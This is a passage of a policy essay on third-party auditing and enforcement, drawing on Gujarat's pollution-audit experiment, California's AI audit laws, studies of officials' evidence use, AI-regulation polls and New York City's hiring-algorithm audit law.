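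False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors under the old system had understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the new system removed nearly 70% of that error. But some false reporting continued, and auditors still reported particulate matter just under the limit at 39% of plants, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when working under the new one. The improvement therefore can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

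Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, a reduction that J-PAL puts at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

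The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The likely reason is that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, which also weakened the extra inspections. It threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when they found one less than 50% over.

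The reform still looks worthwhile. Duflo and colleagues put its cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

### Which change made the difference

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all four. But the accuracy bonus started later than the other three, which allows a rough estimate of its effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at these plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants.

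The bonus may not explain the whole jump. The researchers also used the first year's readings to show auditors how they would score, so some may have responded to the feedback. The number of audit firms working under the new system rose from 18 to 27 between the two years, and the new firms may have been more accurate.

There is weaker evidence that repeat checks by themselves made reports more accurate. Late in the experiment, the researchers began checking plants under the old system too. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked then reported more accurately at those plants, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there as well.

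Higher pay probably did little by itself. The researchers estimate that real measurements cost an auditor 26,000 rupees more per audit than made-up ones, but the new fee was only 21,000 above the old average. Even in the second year, the gap between the highest and lowest rates was 17,500 rupees, less than an auditor could save by making up the readings. On these figures, an auditor who cared only about that year's income would have kept making them up. Many probably feared losing their certification or wanted to be sure of work the following year.

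Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody checks an assigned auditor's work, the plant can bribe him. If plants still choose their auditors, lenient auditors will get more business even when someone checks a few readings. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the tests will be tempted to skip them. This argument is plausible, though it isn't an experimental result, so a law that copies only one or two of the changes can't count on the same effect.

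### Bounties and vigilant pay

For AI, the closest equivalent is a theoretical model. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han imagine private regulators who check AI companies on the government's behalf and can slow down those they catch developing unsafely. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection, and companies see its decision before they choose whether to develop safely. The government can't tell good regulators from bad ones in advance, so paying them all a flat fee doesn't help, because a careless regulator gets the same fee and saves the cost of detection.

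The paper compares two other ways to pay regulators. A bounty rewards a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. Vigilant pay goes to every regulator, but a regulator that misses an unsafe company loses it.

Suppose good detection costs a regulator 1 and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, a careless regulator catches nobody, and the government pays 2. (The paper's standard payment is 1.2, but a bounty that size doesn't cover the cost of detection even when every company is unsafe.) The table shows the regulator's profit under the paper's formulas.

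| How companies behave | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Vigilant pay, careful regulator | Vigilant pay, careless regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | 0.2 | 0 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A bounty makes good detection worthwhile for a regulator only while companies take risks regardless of who is checking them. Once companies behave safely around careful regulators, a careful regulator catches nobody and loses the 1 it spent on detection. It then does better to stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. If careless regulators occasionally caught a violator by luck, a bounty would even reward them for violations that their carelessness attracted.

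Vigilant pay solves this problem because a regulator keeps its fee when it deters violations. If companies respond to how well they are checked, a careful regulator earns 1 and a careless one earns nothing, so the fee only has to exceed the cost of good detection.

Vigilant pay works less well when companies don't respond. If companies are always safe, a careless regulator earns 2 and a careful one only 1, so regulators may grow careless and companies may then start taking risks again. If companies are always unsafe, careful regulators lose money because they keep the fee only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6, the chance of catching both rival companies). A bounty works better in that case, and the paper acknowledges that bounties have some short-run appeal when unsafe conduct is widespread.

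A bigger difficulty is that someone has to discover what the regulators missed. In the model the government always does. If it does so only with probability m, a careless regulator often keeps its fee, and the payment g has to satisfy

g × m > 1

for good detection to pay. If the government discovers a quarter of the misses, the fee must be more than four times the cost of detection. *Both eyes open* accepts that vigilant pay requires a government able to monitor AI companies independently, which is the ability that many governments hope to get from private auditors.

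The model also leaves out false accusations. The paper warns that a bounty tempts regulators to exaggerate or fake violations, but vigilant pay could have a similar effect, because a regulator that calls every company unsafe never misses an unsafe one. Gujarat handled this better by basing the bonus on how close an auditor's reading came to the repeat measurement, so an auditor could lose money by overstating pollution as well as by understating it.

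### California's two audit laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates the independent verification organizations, which the state's Government Operations Agency will designate. AB 1405 covers AI auditors more generally. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only auditors on a public register may check the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. These would include controls for SB 53, California's disclosure law.

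Neither law assigns auditors or sets their fees, so a developer that wants an audit can pick the auditor and negotiate the price. According to GovBuddy's copy of SB 813, a verification organization may charge "reasonable market rates" but may not let its pay depend on the result. Under AB 1405, reasonable pay does not by itself compromise an auditor's independence.

The ban on payment by result stops the crudest kind of deal. New York's attorney general secured a similar change in 2008, when credit rating agencies agreed to take payment for their ratings upfront. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the client.

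AB 1405 has the more detailed rules on independence. An auditor may not evaluate its own work or have a financial interest that would impair its judgment. It may not assign anyone who worked for the developer in the previous 12 months on the matter under audit. Its employees may not look for a job with the developer during the audit, but they can take one the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months. The law also lets an auditor's employees report misconduct to the state and bans retaliation against them.

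The table compares the California laws with the two systems in Gujarat, using some headings from J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*.

| Feature | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed rate | The developer, at market rates |
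| Routine repeat checks | None | 20% of readings | None |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year | None |
| Who must receive the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The developer |

California's system is close to the one that failed in Gujarat, and is weaker in that neither law requires anyone to send an audit report to the state. Verification organizations must report their methods and funding to the agency and the legislature every year, but not their findings. In Gujarat, an honest report mattered because it reached a regulator who punished the worst polluters. A Californian developer may be able to keep a bad report private unless another law or a court forces disclosure.

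The state can remove bad auditors. Under AB 1405 the agency may investigate an auditor after someone reports a violation, and under SB 813 it must write procedures for suspending verification organizations. The Gujarat regulator could also decertify auditors, but the threat did little while nobody was repeating their measurements.

The agency could still improve on this, perhaps by using powers in two bills to require rotation or some repeat checks. SB 813 gives it until January 2028 to write its criteria for verification organizations, although Mondaq gives the publication date as May 2027. AB 1405 lets it adopt further standards of independence. Random assignment would probably need a new law, because a developer that dislikes its assigned auditor can now go without an audit.

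The Gujarat results were fairly well known when California wrote these laws. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from one of the study's funders, describes how the researchers promoted them within Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Whether or not the California legislature considered them, it kept the arrangement that had worked badly in Gujarat and left out the changes that improved it.

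### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a voluntary framework, so developers need a reason to take part. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes a March 2025 version that gave certified developers immunity from civil suits over harm caused by their AI. By May, the bill offered only the rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations. Under the final law, an audit is merely relevant to a lawsuit.

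This last reward is a little odd, since a court can consider the fact that a developer was audited even if the developer did badly in the audit. The law also doesn't specify whether the audit counts for or against the developer. A developer that paid for an audit, learned of a danger and ignored it might look worse in court than one that was never audited.

A stronger reward would attract more developers, but it would also put more pressure on certifiers to approve them. Auditors in Gujarat falsified readings for a few hundred dollars, and far more money could be at stake for an AI developer. Suppose a developer faces a 10% chance of a lawsuit that would cost it $500 million, and an honest audit costs $2 million. Immunity from the lawsuit is worth $50 million to the developer, so it would pay for the honest audit, but it would pay much more for a certifier who is sure to approve it.

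How large a reward is safe therefore depends on who controls the certifier. Immunity would be quite dangerous if developers could look for a lenient certifier, and less risky if the state assigned certifiers and checked their work. Even when the certifier is honest, immunity removes much of the developer's financial reason to fix dangers that the certifier missed. California weakened the reward, which made developers less tempted to buy a lenient audit but also gave them less reason to buy any audit.

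### Verifiers inside companies and compulsory audits

On 18 September, in Executive Order N-9-26, Newsom asked for advice on placing verification organizations inside frontier companies. The order doesn't settle who would choose or pay these verifiers.

A verifier inside the company could notice a skipped safety test as it happened, but would also work beside the developer's staff every day. Bazerman and co-authors, cited by Duflo and colleagues, suggest that auditors deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The Gujarat results are more hopeful, since the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed, but those firms spent about three days a year at each plant. Payment by an outside party and regular rotation would probably matter more for verifiers who spend all year at one company.

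Illinois's SB 315 makes annual audits mandatory from 2028. California's approach and promises such as the White House accord's outside auditor leave audits optional, which is a serious weakness because the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to order one. There are hints of this even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory but around 30% of plants filed none in a given year. Some had closed or claimed to be exempt, but Duflo and colleagues suspect that, under the old system, especially dirty plants avoided filing.

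Requiring audits does not make them honest, however. Both groups of plants in Gujarat had to submit annual audits, so the requirement does not explain why one group's reports improved. If Illinois developers hire their own auditors and nobody repeats the tests, the state will have something like Gujarat's old system. Annual audits can strengthen the conflict of interest, because an auditor who upsets a client loses many years of fees instead of one.

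There are also far fewer frontier developers than plants in Gujarat. An auditor with six possible clients loses a sixth of the market by offending one of them. Auditors could still be assigned at random, but each would need a long time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is costly, as in financial auditing. They also note that an auditor's reputation matters more in a market with few firms, but they think American experience shows that reputation is not enough without oversight.

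### The objection about standards

Businesses have objected that there are no agreed standards for AI audits. At a hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature", according to Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings. She argued that a register without clear standards would lead to audits of inconsistent quality and cause distrust. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, made a milder objection in 2025. It told the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were expensive.

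Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied at the hearing that companies depend on audited financial statements and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI. But companies also hire and pay their financial auditors, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, once testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

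AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards as far as practicable, limit duplicate work, and convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. If legislatures waited for the auditing profession to mature, they might wait a long time, because auditors have little reason to agree on methods before anyone needs their reports.

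Gujarat also shows that clear standards are not enough to make auditors report honestly. Its limit for particulate matter was a single number, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors used standard procedures to measure it, but most of them still reported whatever suited the plant.

The Chamber has a point about repeat checks, which depend on two people measuring the same thing in the same way. If two auditors test a model for dangerous abilities with different methods and disagree, an overseer can't tell which was careless, so it is very hard to pay auditors for accuracy. A second auditor could instead rerun a random sample of the first auditor's tests on the same version of the model, without knowing the earlier results. That would reveal made-up or careless results even if nobody agreed on how safe the model was.

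## What officials and the public prefer, compared with measured effects

California's lawmakers kept an auditing arrangement that had failed in Gujarat, and it is unclear whether they knew about the failure. An official who picks a weak tool may not know it is weak, or may know and pick it for other reasons. Hardly any research examines this for AI, but three studies of local government compare what officials chose or preferred with what experiments had measured.

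### Paying walkers or paying charities

Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa (2025), in *Scaling Charitable Incentives*, measured how well two rewards got people in Japan to walk more, then asked the people who run such programmes what they preferred and expected. The study's design is useful here, but its results are not direct evidence about AI, because it concerned walking and neither tool was a sanction.

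In February 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 808 smartphone users around Tokyo and Osaka to four groups for a week. One group earned 10 yen (about 7 cents) for every 1,000 steps, up to 12,000 steps a day. A second group earned the same amount for an earthquake relief fund. A third group chose between the two, and a control group only got a message encouraging them to walk.

People who earned money walked 1,006 more steps a day relative to the control group, on a baseline of about 5,700. With donations the increase was 170 steps, which could easily be chance (p = 0.452). Sasaki and colleagues call this a "precisely estimated null", which overstates its precision. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −270 to +610 steps, so donations might have had more than half the effect of money. The difference between the two rewards is clear (p < 0.001), and 81% of the people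 who had a choice took the money. The effect of money disappeared the week after the payments stopped.

A year later the researchers surveyed 1,200 local government officials and 1,200 company employees with experience of relevant work, such as public health or staff welfare. Respondents first made a series of choices between hypothetical programmes that differed in the type of reward, the cost and the effects on steps, health, participation, generosity and the organiser's popularity. The researchers then told them the experiment's results for money and asked them to predict the results for donations, with a bonus for predictions within 5%.

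| | Measured | Officials | Company employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily steps with money | 6,740 | told in advance | told in advance |
| Daily steps with donations | 5,905 | 6,876 (average prediction) | about 6,900 (average prediction) |
| Share choosing donations over money | 18.8% | 55.2% (average prediction) | 53.8% (average prediction) |
| Value placed on a money reward, per participant | | 5,943 yen | 6,228 yen |
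| Value placed on a donation reward, per participant | | 4,697 yen | 6,909 yen |

Both groups overestimated the effect of donations by about 1,000 steps, so their average prediction was higher than the result for money. Most respondents still ranked the two correctly. The median official predicted 6,300 steps for donations, and only 40% expected donations to beat money. The figure for money may also have raised predictions, although Sasaki and colleagues think this effect was limited.

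The officials' preferences were closer to the evidence than their predictions were. They valued money slightly more than donations, although the difference was not significant. This comparison holds cost and results constant, so it shows that they had no special liking for donations. An official with these preferences and accurate beliefs would probably choose money. In the past, 45% of local governments had run sports events with financial rewards, compared with 25% that had run events with charitable ones. Money also had the larger measured effect, and the officials' main mistake was to think the gap was small.

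Officials valued an improvement in participants' health at 3,664 yen, compared with 2,404 yen for an equal percentage improvement in step counts. Popularity also mattered, and donations may have been the more popular reward. In a separate survey of 2,400 adults, people rated a local government 0.90 points higher on a ten-point scale if its walking event raised donations, and 0.51 points higher if it paid the walkers. The difference is only weakly significant, but it suggests why an official might reasonably choose donations even though they are less effective. A voluntary AI safety accord could appeal to a government for a similar reason.

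Sasaki and colleagues can't tell whether officials prefer donations because they overestimate how well donations work, or overestimate their effect because they already like what donations stand for.

### Cities that had tested the measures themselves

Unlike the Japanese officials, who were guessing about an experiment they had not seen, the officials in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) had helped to run the experiments. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 US cities worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies behavioural science to public services, on 73 randomised trials of letters, emails and other messages. One trial tested whether a simpler letter would get more people to pay overdue traffic fines. The researchers later spent a year contacting every department involved to find out whether it had kept using the version it had tested.

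On average the new messages raised the response rate from about 15% to 17%. Cities adopted them in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27%.

Whether a message worked in its trial made surprisingly little difference to whether the city adopted it. Cities adopted 30% of the messages that had a positive and statistically significant effect, 25% of those with a positive but insignificant effect, and 25% of those that seemed to make things worse. The size of the effect may have mattered more. Adoption rose from 17% in the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% in the third with the largest. With only about 24 trials in each third, that difference could be due to chance, but it is too large to support the claim that officials ignored the results.

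The best predictor of adoption, by far, was whether the city had already been sending a similar message before the trial. Cities adopted the tested version in 14 of 21 cases when they had, compared with 6 of 52 when the message was new. The gap was just as large within individual cities, and it also appeared for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. When cities didn't adopt a new message, they usually sent nothing.

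DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. Changing the wording of a letter that already goes out every month takes one decision, but a new letter needs staff, a routine and someone responsible for it. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the problem, since staff who said they remembered the results were right in 14 of 15 cases. Asked what would help them adopt successful messages, city employees named priority from decision-makers as a key factor and stronger evidence as among the least helpful. Cities got only about a third of the improvement that adopting every effective message would have brought.

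### Mayors who were shown the research

Officials elsewhere may never hear about the evidence. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested the effect of telling them. At a 2016 convention for Brazilian mayors, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. The presenter explained what earlier experiments had found and which features made the letters work, such as stating the deadline, mentioning possible fines and audits, and saying that most people pay on time. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

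Between 15 and 24 months later, 31.7% of the municipalities in the comparison group were using reminders. Attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3), just short of significance at the usual 5% level. The average effect across all invited mayors was about 4 points.

In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn the results of a study of early childhood programmes. After seeing a study, they moved their estimates towards its findings, and moved them further when the study was large. About a quarter didn't change their estimates. The researchers found no sign that officials gave more weight to results that confirmed what they already believed.

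Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well. They also chose a measure that is cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously controversial.

Officials sometimes lack evidence and sometimes fail to act on the evidence they have. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data, the research appeared to have more influence on municipalities that were already sending taxpayers some kind of message, although they note that another model could explain the pattern. This suggests that evidence helps most when officials can use it to adjust something their office already does.

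If AI overseers behave similarly, they will use evidence to adjust their existing tools more readily than to adopt new ones. The European AI Office could redirect its requests for information without setting up a new institution. California would probably need a new law before it could assign auditors to developers at random, however good the results from Gujarat. The measures in the American and Brazilian studies were also only messages, whereas fining a frontier developer involves lawyers, lobbyists and political risk. However, AI incidents get prominent news coverage, so political leaders may give AI oversight the priority that city employees said their letters lacked.

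### What people say about regulating AI

For AI there are plenty of surveys, but they ask mostly about other things. One of the largest is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, the same basic method as the Japanese researchers' survey of officials. Each respondent saw two proposals for regulating AI side by side, chose one and rated both from 1 to 7. A computer randomly filled in three features of each proposal:

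- whether its purpose was to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation
- whether government authorities or technology firms would develop it
- whether it would apply at the national or the international level

Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Because the features varied at random, the researchers could compare all the proposals from governments with all those from firms, and differences in the other two features would average out.

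None of the features in the survey compares rewards with sanctions or mentions penalties, inspections or audits. The closest is the choice between governments and firms, which concerns only who develops the rules. Respondents could not say, for example, that they wanted engineers at technology firms to write a standard and a prosecutor to enforce it.

People chose proposals from governments about 3 percentage points more often than proposals from firms, while the gap between safety and innovation was 12 points. Both figures understate the preferences somewhat, because the two proposals matched on any given feature in about 43% of pairs, and those pairs pull the averages towards 50%. If q is the share of people who pick the government's proposal when the other comes from firms, the expected gap is

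0.57 × (2q − 1).

A gap of 3 points gives a q of about 53%, so people were almost evenly split even when choosing directly between governments and firms. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States favoured governments, while Brazilians slightly favoured firms and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The preference for governments was weaker in the first set of questions than in later ones, which may mean some people were forming a view as they answered.

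The ratings are even less informative about which arrangement people want, because respondents on average rated the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale too. Someone who asked only about self-regulation by firms might have concluded that the public supported it.

Recent American polls come a bit closer to enforcement. In a Quinnipiac University poll published shortly after the White House accord, 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, according to El Balad's *استطلاع*, an Arabic news report. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes an online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September 2026, in which most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role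 in setting safety standards. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test to hold developers accountable.

Americans therefore seem to want more than promises, but these results don't show what they would do to a company that refused. A person who supports "requiring" a standard may have in mind a fine, a ban or nothing in particular. None of these reports gives figures on support for fines, liability, licensing or subsidies, and the respondents were members of the public, who would not have to apply these measures. No comparable survey of regulators, prosecutors and certifiers seems to exist, though one would reveal more about how overseers choose.

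The September polls came after the Hugging Face break-in and public warnings from AI researchers, which may also have affected the results. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) notes that support tends to rise when people learn about specific risks, and that it depends on how the regulation is framed. Public knowledge of actual laws such as the AI Act is limited. Some people support legal limits in principle but think the current ones go too far or not far enough.

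### Why support doesn't predict compliance

Public approval of a sanction doesn't by itself make it larger or more likely, so it shouldn't matter to a developer that cares only about money. If skipping a test is worth $100 million to the developer, a $1 million fine won't get it to run the test, even if 90% of voters approve of the fine. An order blocking the model's release might, even if only 30% approve.

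In the Japanese study, the public gave local governments at least as much credit for donations as for money, although only money clearly got people walking. Similarly, few voters in Innsbruck accepted strong punishment, even though it raised contributions when the experimenters imposed it.

Asking experts instead of the public may not solve the problem. DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people, most of them researchers or staff of behavioural science units, to predict which messages cities would adopt. The forecasters expected an existing message to raise adoption by 11 percentage points, but the actual difference was 55. Companies' statements about a law are no more reliable, because their positions change, as OpenAI's did on SB 53, California's disclosure law.

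Public support may still affect how long a regime lasts. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules in line with public preferences are more likely to secure compliance, keep people's trust and survive politically. They rely on earlier research for this, as their own survey didn't measure any of these outcomes. The point about survival seems sound. Suppose one tool raises compliance by 20 percentage points but is so unpopular that the next government abolishes it after two years, while another raises compliance by 10 points and lasts for six. The second tool produces more extra compliance in total, 60 point-years against 40. But popularity can also keep an ineffective tool in place for years, so public support is only an advantage if the tool has some effect.

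It is less clear that legitimacy would make a frontier developer comply day to day. A person may pay her taxes partly because she thinks the tax office treats people fairly, but a company answers to its investors, and public approval of the regulator would affect it mainly through customers, employees and politicians. An overseer's legitimacy can matter more directly in public goods experiments, as it did for the elected punishers in Baldassarri and Grossman's study.

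### A test with AI companies

The Japanese design could be adapted to AI. Researchers would pick one safety task, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, and a few tools that an overseer could realistically use, such as a fine, preference in government purchasing and public naming. An outside team would rerun some of the tests so that a company couldn't pass by filing a false report.

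Before anyone knew the results, staff at regulators, prosecutors' offices and certifiers would say which tool they would choose and predict how many companies would comply under each. They would earn a bonus for accurate predictions. They would know the compliance rate without any tool, but not the rate with any of them, because seeing one of those results might pull their predictions towards it. They would also choose between hypothetical regimes that differed in compliance, cost, legal risk and popularity, which would show how much they care about each.

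The researchers would then assign the tools to companies at random. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 50% to 70%, they would need about 93 companies per group, or roughly 370 for three tools and a group with no tool. Few companies train frontier models, so most participants would have to be smaller firms that build or adapt AI systems, which may have less to gain by cutting corners. With frontier developers, the researchers could vary the tool from one safety task to the next, but a developer that had just paid a fine over one task would probably be more careful with the others, making it harder to separate the tools' effects.

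A public authority may also be unable to fine one company and reward another for the same conduct. It could more easily randomise its letters, as many of the American cities did, with some reminding companies of the possible fine and others describing the advantages of complying. This would test only the effect of announcing each tool, but it is cheap and would fit into a routine that many agencies already have.

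The researchers could score each overseer's choice by subtracting the compliance rate under the chosen tool from the rate under the best tool. Suppose 80% of companies comply when they face a fine and 65% when they are offered preference in purchasing. If 60% of overseers choose the purchasing preference and the rest choose the fine, average compliance is 9 percentage points lower than if they had all chosen the fine. The overseers' predictions would help explain why some chose the less effective tool. Those who expected the purchasing preference to work better were mistaken about its effect, and those who predicted correctly but chose it anyway must have wanted something besides compliance.

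Finally, the researchers would show the results to a random half of the overseers and let everyone choose again. Some results should concern tools that the overseer's agency already uses, and others tools that would need a new procedure. If overseers act on the evidence only for the tools they already use, inertia is a likely cause, as it was in the American cities. The researchers would have to check what the agencies were doing a year or two later, because an official can change a survey answer without changing what the agency does.

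## New York City's audit law for hiring algorithms

New York City is one of the few places where outsiders have checked how an agency enforces an AI rule that carries fines. The rule, Local Law 144, applies to employers who use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotion, not to the companies that build the software, let alone frontier developers. It can show how a sanction works in practice, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic would respond to one.

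### What the law requires

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), Local Law 144 requires employers that use a hiring algorithm to have it independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or how highly it scores them. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, for example, women have an "impact ratio" of 0.7. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

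New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Since then, the department has relied mainly on complaints from the public.

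The department also wrote the rules on which tools the law covers. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much their recruiters say they rely on it.

### 391 employers, 18 audits

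Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for the audits about four months after enforcement began. They listed employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, added leading providers of internships and employers whose audits they had found in a pilot study, and removed those with no presence near the city. They randomly picked 391 of the remaining 511. They had 155 students search the employers' websites and profiles on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

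They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Only 11 had published both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The share with audits is probably lower among all the city's employers, because the researchers deliberately included employers with known audits. The count of notices may be too low, because employers can send the notice to applicants by email or post and the students didn't apply for any jobs.

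The study can't show whether the 95% of employers with no published audit broke the law. An employer may not use a hiring tool, or may use one and have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover it. It may also still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit and be hiding it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has violated the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

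The published audits looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that. Some of those auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in the city had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8. Auditors in Gujarat had made up readings to keep plants under the limit, but even honest and independent auditors would not have solved the problem in New York, because employers could withhold bad results.

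The number of audit reports stayed low. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find up to November 2024. They found 44, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

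These are potential violations that nobody has ruled on, and one company may account for several. But even if half were not violations, the department would still have missed most of the rest. DLA Piper reports that the department's staff had not used their own "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the department was checking employers that had made some effort to comply and largely not examining those that had published nothing.

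The department could have learned about the others from complaints, but *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) notes that it received very few. In September 2024 a spokesperson told Columbia News Service that there had been none (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). Part of the reason may be that complaints got lost. When the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general information line, to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

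Even with better call handling, job applicants would have trouble detecting violations. An underpaid worker can often see the problem on a payslip, but an applicant rejected by software usually receives only the rejection. If the employer illegally failed to give notice, she may never learn that software was used. The employers who ignore the law most completely are therefore the least likely to draw a complaint.

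The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but with so few complaints and such lenient reviews, it would have had little evidence either way. It also cited a shortage of resources. In testimony on a bill about automation, the department had described the subject as "outside the scope of the agency" and promised an "education-first" approach.

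Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to look for violations proactively, whereas the Comptroller's staff concluded that the department has this power and rarely uses it. The department itself cited resources as the reason it rarely looked, which suggests that the Comptroller's staff are right.

### The fine an employer could expect

On paper, the fine can be large. An employer that broke the law every day for a year, at $1,500 a day, would owe $547,500, which Wright and colleagues give as the theoretical maximum. The total could be higher, since the law doesn't specify whether to count violations by tool, by applicant or by job advert. It could also be very small. Under the department's 2022 penalty schedule, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2022) reproduces, a first violation costs $375, and that would be the whole fine if the department charged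 an employer with only one day's use.

Under the deterrence condition, p × F ≥ G, even the maximum fine deters little when detection is poor. If complying costs an employer $20,000 a year (a hypothetical figure), a 3.7% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to make compliance worthwhile. But a violation leads to a fine only if somebody complains, the complaint reaches the department, and the department recognises the violation. The Comptroller's figures suggest that a complaint has about a 25% chance of reaching the department and, based on the review of the 32 companies, that the department has a one in 17 chance of recognising the violation. Nobody knows the chance of a complaint, so the table uses several values.

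| Chance that a violation draws a complaint | Chance that it reaches the department | Chance that the department recognises it | Overall chance of a fine | Expected fine per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 1 in 17 | 0.15% | about $800 |
| 100% | 25% | 1 in 17 | 1.5% | about $8,100 |
| 10% | 100% | 80% | 8% | $43,800 |
| 1% | 100% | 80% | 0.8% | $4,380 |

The first row is a rough guess at conditions during the Comptroller's review. It probably overstates the expected fine, because it assumes that one violation in ten would prompt a complaint and that the department would impose the maximum whenever it recognised a violation. On the other hand, the one-in-17 figure comes from reviews of published audits, and the department might look harder at a specific complaint. On these figures, the expected fine would have to be about 25 times larger to match the cost of complying. The city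 could achieve that by raising the maximum to nearly $14 million, or by keeping the current maximum, routing every complaint correctly and recognising four violations in five, as in the third row. But if only one violation in a hundred draws a complaint, better routing and recognition would not be enough, and the department would have to find violations itself.

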